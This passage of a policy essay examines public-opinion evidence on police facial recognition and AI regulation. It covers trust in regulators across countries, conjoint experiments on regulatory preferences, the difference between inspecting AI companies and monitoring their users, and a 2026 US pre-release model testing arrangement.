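Kugler sensibly proposes using polls to set a minimum level of privacy protection. A government should not use facial recognition in ways that make most people uncomfortable, but majority comfort does not entitle it to go ahead. He draws on the philosopher Anita Allen, who regards privacy as a precondition of a liberal and egalitarian society because people need it to try out ideas and ways of living. If so, people who give up their own privacy may also be giving up something that others depend on. Kugler's respondents were almost as comfortable with a live search of a whole city as with identifying a suspect from one picture, but he would still require a stricter warrant for the live search.

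Majority support is useful as a minimum requirement for legitimacy because majority opposition is stronger evidence against a system than majority approval is for it. The police cannot easily claim to act on the public's behalf when most people object to being scanned. Even if most people approve, it still matters whether they understood the system, whether the law limits it, and who suffers from its mistakes. Surveys can measure understanding if they test what respondents know, and can help show who suffers from mistakes if they include enough people from the groups most affected.

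Deliberation can improve on an ordinary poll. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 members of the public, who heard from experts, police and campaigners before making recommendations. Fifty people are too few to measure national opinion, but the members knew far more about the subject than most poll respondents do.

Even a perfectly informed majority could not settle the moral and legal questions of how many wrongful stops are too many, or whether people have a right to cross a city without the police checking who they are. Public opinion is one reason to answer these questions a particular way, but people who disagree are still entitled to an argument based on more than majority support.

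## Does the public support oversight of AI itself?

Besides using AI, governments are taking powers over it, such as the power to test a company's most capable models before release or to order a harmful product off the market. Most people want AI regulated, but pollsters have asked much less about how far a regulator's powers should go and what people would give up for them.

### How many people want AI regulated

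The best British evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. Of the 5,650 people invited from a randomly recruited panel, 3,513 (62%) took part. When asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, compared with 62% two years earlier. The size of the rise is approximate because the two samples differed in composition. People across the political spectrum chose laws and regulations, according to NatCen, the research organisation that runs the panel.

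Comfort is only a rough guide to support, because someone already relaxed about AI may want it regulated but not tick regulation when asked what would make them more comfortable. In late 2025, the institute asked 1,928 UK adults about regulation directly, and 89% thought it important that AI be regulated independently (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). The same share agreed that companies should hold back AI products until they are proven safe, even if that slows progress.

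Parker works for the institute and argues for binding rules, and people tend to agree with statements like this one. But respondents did not agree with everything, since only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI even if that meant lighter rules. The 89% figure reflects people's priorities more than support for a policy they have thought through. Nobody can prove that a chatbot is safe in every use, yet 40% of people in the 2024 survey had already used one.

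The widest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. 70% believed that regulation was needed (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*), and 43% considered current regulation adequate (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*). At least 13% must have held both views, so people who say regulation is needed do not always want more of it.

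*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters in the United States said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a research centre that uses a probability sample. In that poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

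Americans are also wary of AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with probability samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The size of the gap depended on the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, but 37% chose a middle option. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. People who worry about AI may still not want the government to regulate it, so these surveys don't measure support for regulation.

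### Whom people trust to regulate it

In many countries, far fewer people trust the regulator than want regulation. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. It was 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, according to IT-Online, and about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa.

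In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. The gap was 35 points in Greece. In most countries, supporters of the governing party also trusted their country to regulate AI more than other people did, so a change of government could change who trusts the regulator even if its work stayed the same.

People trust the European Union to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China, where most leading AI companies are based. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American agency can inspect an American developer much more easily than a Greek or Kenyan agency can, so many people may have to rely on a foreign regulator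 they do not trust.

Americans do not trust their own government much either. In another survey, cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. If that 31% and the 77% who thought regulation urgent in the Fox News poll described the same public, at least 46% of Americans would think regulation urgent but not trust the government to do it responsibly.

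The gap in Britain is easier to measure because one poll covered both views. In Parker's figures, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. At least 73% must therefore have wanted independent regulation and doubted the government's motives. Some probably took "independent" to mean free of ministers and others free of companies, but the published results do not separate the two groups.

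#### Companies, experts and partnerships

Polls can make companies look either popular or unpopular as overseers of AI, depending on whether they ask about responsibility or authority. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked people who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. An independent regulator and the companies developing AI each got 58%, with over-55s preferring the regulator and people under 45 the companies. But people can hold companies responsible for safety without wanting them to oversee themselves. In the same survey, more than three-quarters thought it "very important" that the government or regulators, and not only companies, have a set of powers over AI.

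When Fox News asked American voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the 61% who chose a public authority were split among three options.

Fathom's *AI Governance* gives a different ranking. It found that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61% trusted technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, so the 71% favors its position, but the 61% for companies does not. The results differ from Fox's partly because Fathom's respondents could trust several groups, while Fox's voters each chose one option.

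Americans also seem to like arrangements that share control. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* offered respondents six options: their own government, another country's government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight. They preferred the two partnerships, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important. Americans, Britons and Germans had likewise favoured a public-private partnership for facial recognition in the 2019 survey. A partnership may appeal to people who distrust both sides and hope that each will restrain the other. It could also leave nobody clearly accountable, a drawback that a short list of options does not show.

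### Which kinds of regulation people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest experiment on these choices, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. They first asked whether AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.28, well above the midpoint of 4.

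People who considered AI risky agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it. Trust in government made no detectable difference. By contrast, people who trust the police support police facial recognition far more than other people do.

The most likely reason is that the two questions concern power over different people. People who support facial recognition agree to let the police check their own faces, while people who support AI regulation probably picture an agency checking a company. The regulation question also didn't say who would regulate, so people who distrust ministers could imagine a court or an expert body. Trust might matter much more if the question named a particular ministry.

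Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two proposals with randomly varied features. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

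People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose rules written by government only about three points more often than rules written by companies, and preferred international rules to national ones by a similar margin. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim or the same author, which happened about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time, and when the authors differed, the government proposal must have won about 53%.

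So the purpose of regulation mattered much more than who would write it. Purpose also mattered more than the choice between police and government in the survey by Ritchie and colleagues. Countries disagreed somewhat, though, which the averages don't show.

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Government | National |
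| UK | 5.54 | Government | International |
| US | 5.40 | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |

India has the lowest support for regulation in this study, but the highest trust in the regulator in Pew's study. Support in the United States is fairly high, though trust is low. Trust in the state evidently does not explain which countries want regulation most. The averages are only a rough guide to national differences, because people in some countries choose higher numbers on any scale. Chinese respondents, for example, rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

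The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China and India it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries at an earlier stage of development put more weight on growth. Across all seven countries, respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents and a stronger preference for government authority. Officials who design AI rules mostly come from this group, so their own preferences may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

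About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. A more serious limit is that the experiment varied who would develop the rules but did not mention who would enforce them. Someone might accept technical standards written by companies, as happens in many industries, but want a public inspector to check compliance.

#### What the experiments leave out

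The experiment did not mention trade-offs for any proposal. Another Fathom survey, of 2,036 Americans, suggests that trade-offs could lower support. In that survey, 47% supported international cooperation on AI, but 34% did if the United States had to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). If the same people answered both questions in turn, comparing the two may have exaggerated the drop. Even so, Americans' support for a multinational body may depend on their assuming that the United States would keep the final say.

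In Parker's figures, 82% of people in Britain supported mandatory safety testing. The published results do not compare mandatory with voluntary testing, so they don't show that these people would reject the voluntary kind. The 89% who would delay unsafe products accepted slower progress, but the survey statement did not specify how long the delay would be or what they would miss.

None of these experiments compares a binding regime with a voluntary one, or an independent inspector with a government department. Researchers have only begun to test how the make-up of a regulator's board affects trust. Such work is rare across the field. Of the 251 publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 12.4% used survey experiments, and 17 dealt mainly with AI ethics and governance.

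A useful experiment would describe the same testing agency to everyone but randomly vary whether companies could refuse its tests, whether ministers could overrule it, and whether the tests delayed new products by a week or six months. The results could show how much independence raises support and delay lowers it.

### Inspecting companies and monitoring users

Oversight of AI can involve inspecting developers or monitoring their customers. An inspector might test a model, read the developer's safety results or check the company's security. To monitor customers, the state might require companies to verify users' identities, store their conversations and report suspicious ones. This monitoring could help catch someone seeking instructions for a biological weapon, but it would also expose the private questions of millions of other people.

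The British polls mainly cover powers over companies and products. In the 2024 survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The other powers listed were setting safety standards, getting safety information from developers and "actively" monitoring the risks posed by AI systems. Respondents could have read monitoring as watching the software or watching its users, so support for it does not show that people accept checks on users.

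None of the polls described here asked whether the state should be able to monitor AI users. The closest result in the 2024 survey is that 83% of respondents were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. Monitoring would send data the other way, from companies to the state. The result shows that people care about such transfers, but they might be more willing to accept one that could prevent an attack.

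The conditions that affect acceptance of police AI may carry over to oversight of AI, but most of the evidence for this is indirect.

| Condition | Inspecting companies | Monitoring users |
|---|---|---|
| Limited purpose | Untested; probably matters less | Untested; probably matters a great deal |
| Trusted operator | Trust in government did not predict general support for regulation; its effect on inspection is untested | Untested; probably matters much as it does for the police |
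| Independent check | Popular in Britain, but its effect on support is untested | Untested; people might want approval for each search |

Limits on how the state may use the information it collects probably matter less for company inspections, because test results reveal little about private individuals. Developers would still object if an agency used safety tests to collect trade secrets or punish a company for its politics. Stored chatbot conversations could be used for many more purposes. Most Americans accepted licence plate readers for finding missing children but not for monitoring protests. A government that kept chatbot records to prevent terrorism might face similar opposition if it later searched them for immigration offences.

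Research on police surveillance suggests how people might judge different kinds of monitoring. Most of Kugler's respondents tolerated a city-wide search for one car thief. By analogy, people might accept a search of AI records for a particular suspect but reject a permanent log of everybody's conversations. The analogy could fail, because a conversation about an illness or a marriage is more private than a face in the street. In Guo and Kostka's experiment in China, personal surveillance bothered people more than public cameras did. The experiment was not about AI oversight, but it supports extra caution about reading conversations.

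People probably want independent checks on company inspections too, since large majorities in Britain already favour an independent AI regulator. But they may want a different kind of check for inspecting a company than for reading a person's messages. They might want experts with no financial ties to the company in the first case, and a judge to approve the search beforehand in the second, as for a phone tap. A poll that asked only about "independent oversight" would not distinguish between these preferences.

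Inspecting an AI company can turn into monitoring its users. Laboratory tests do not reveal everything a model does once millions of people use it, so an inspector has good reason to ask for real conversations. A law could limit inspectors to samples with names removed, though a long conversation may still reveal who wrote it. Pollsters could test where support ends by telling one random group that inspectors see only laboratory results, another that they see anonymised conversations, and a third that they see users' names as well. Until someone does this, a government cannot cite support for regulating AI companies as evidence that the public would accept monitoring of their users.

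### The American testing arrangement

The United States began building a system for pre-release testing in 2026. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

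As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government can therefore delay widely used products under rules the public cannot see.

Americans probably favour the aim of the arrangement more than they favour the people in charge of it. Most voters want AI developed carefully, and in the Fathom survey reported by Axios, 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them. But few voters want the president to oversee AI, and 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was handling AI. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so a change of president would not necessarily solve the problem. None of these polls included a question about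 the testing framework itself.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies could train models to pass published test questions, and a detailed report on how a model helped with a cyberattack could help an attacker. These reasons do not apply to basic facts such as who decides to delay a model, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. Officials could also publish the number of models they have tested and delayed without revealing how the tests work.

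Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell which kind of oversight the public would be supporting. Access to the model alone would let officials inspect it, but access to customers' conversations as well would amount to monitoring, and the polls don't show public support for that. Nothing in the order's stated purpose suggests that officials are reading conversations, but people outside the government can't check without seeing the terms of access.

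Secrecy might also reduce trust. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust fell when people read about AI decisions that nobody could assess. People might react the same way to a secretive human regulator, or they might accept secrecy from an agency that was protecting them from dangerous technology. A new experiment could test this by describing the American framework to everyone and telling a random half that the government has declined to publish its details.
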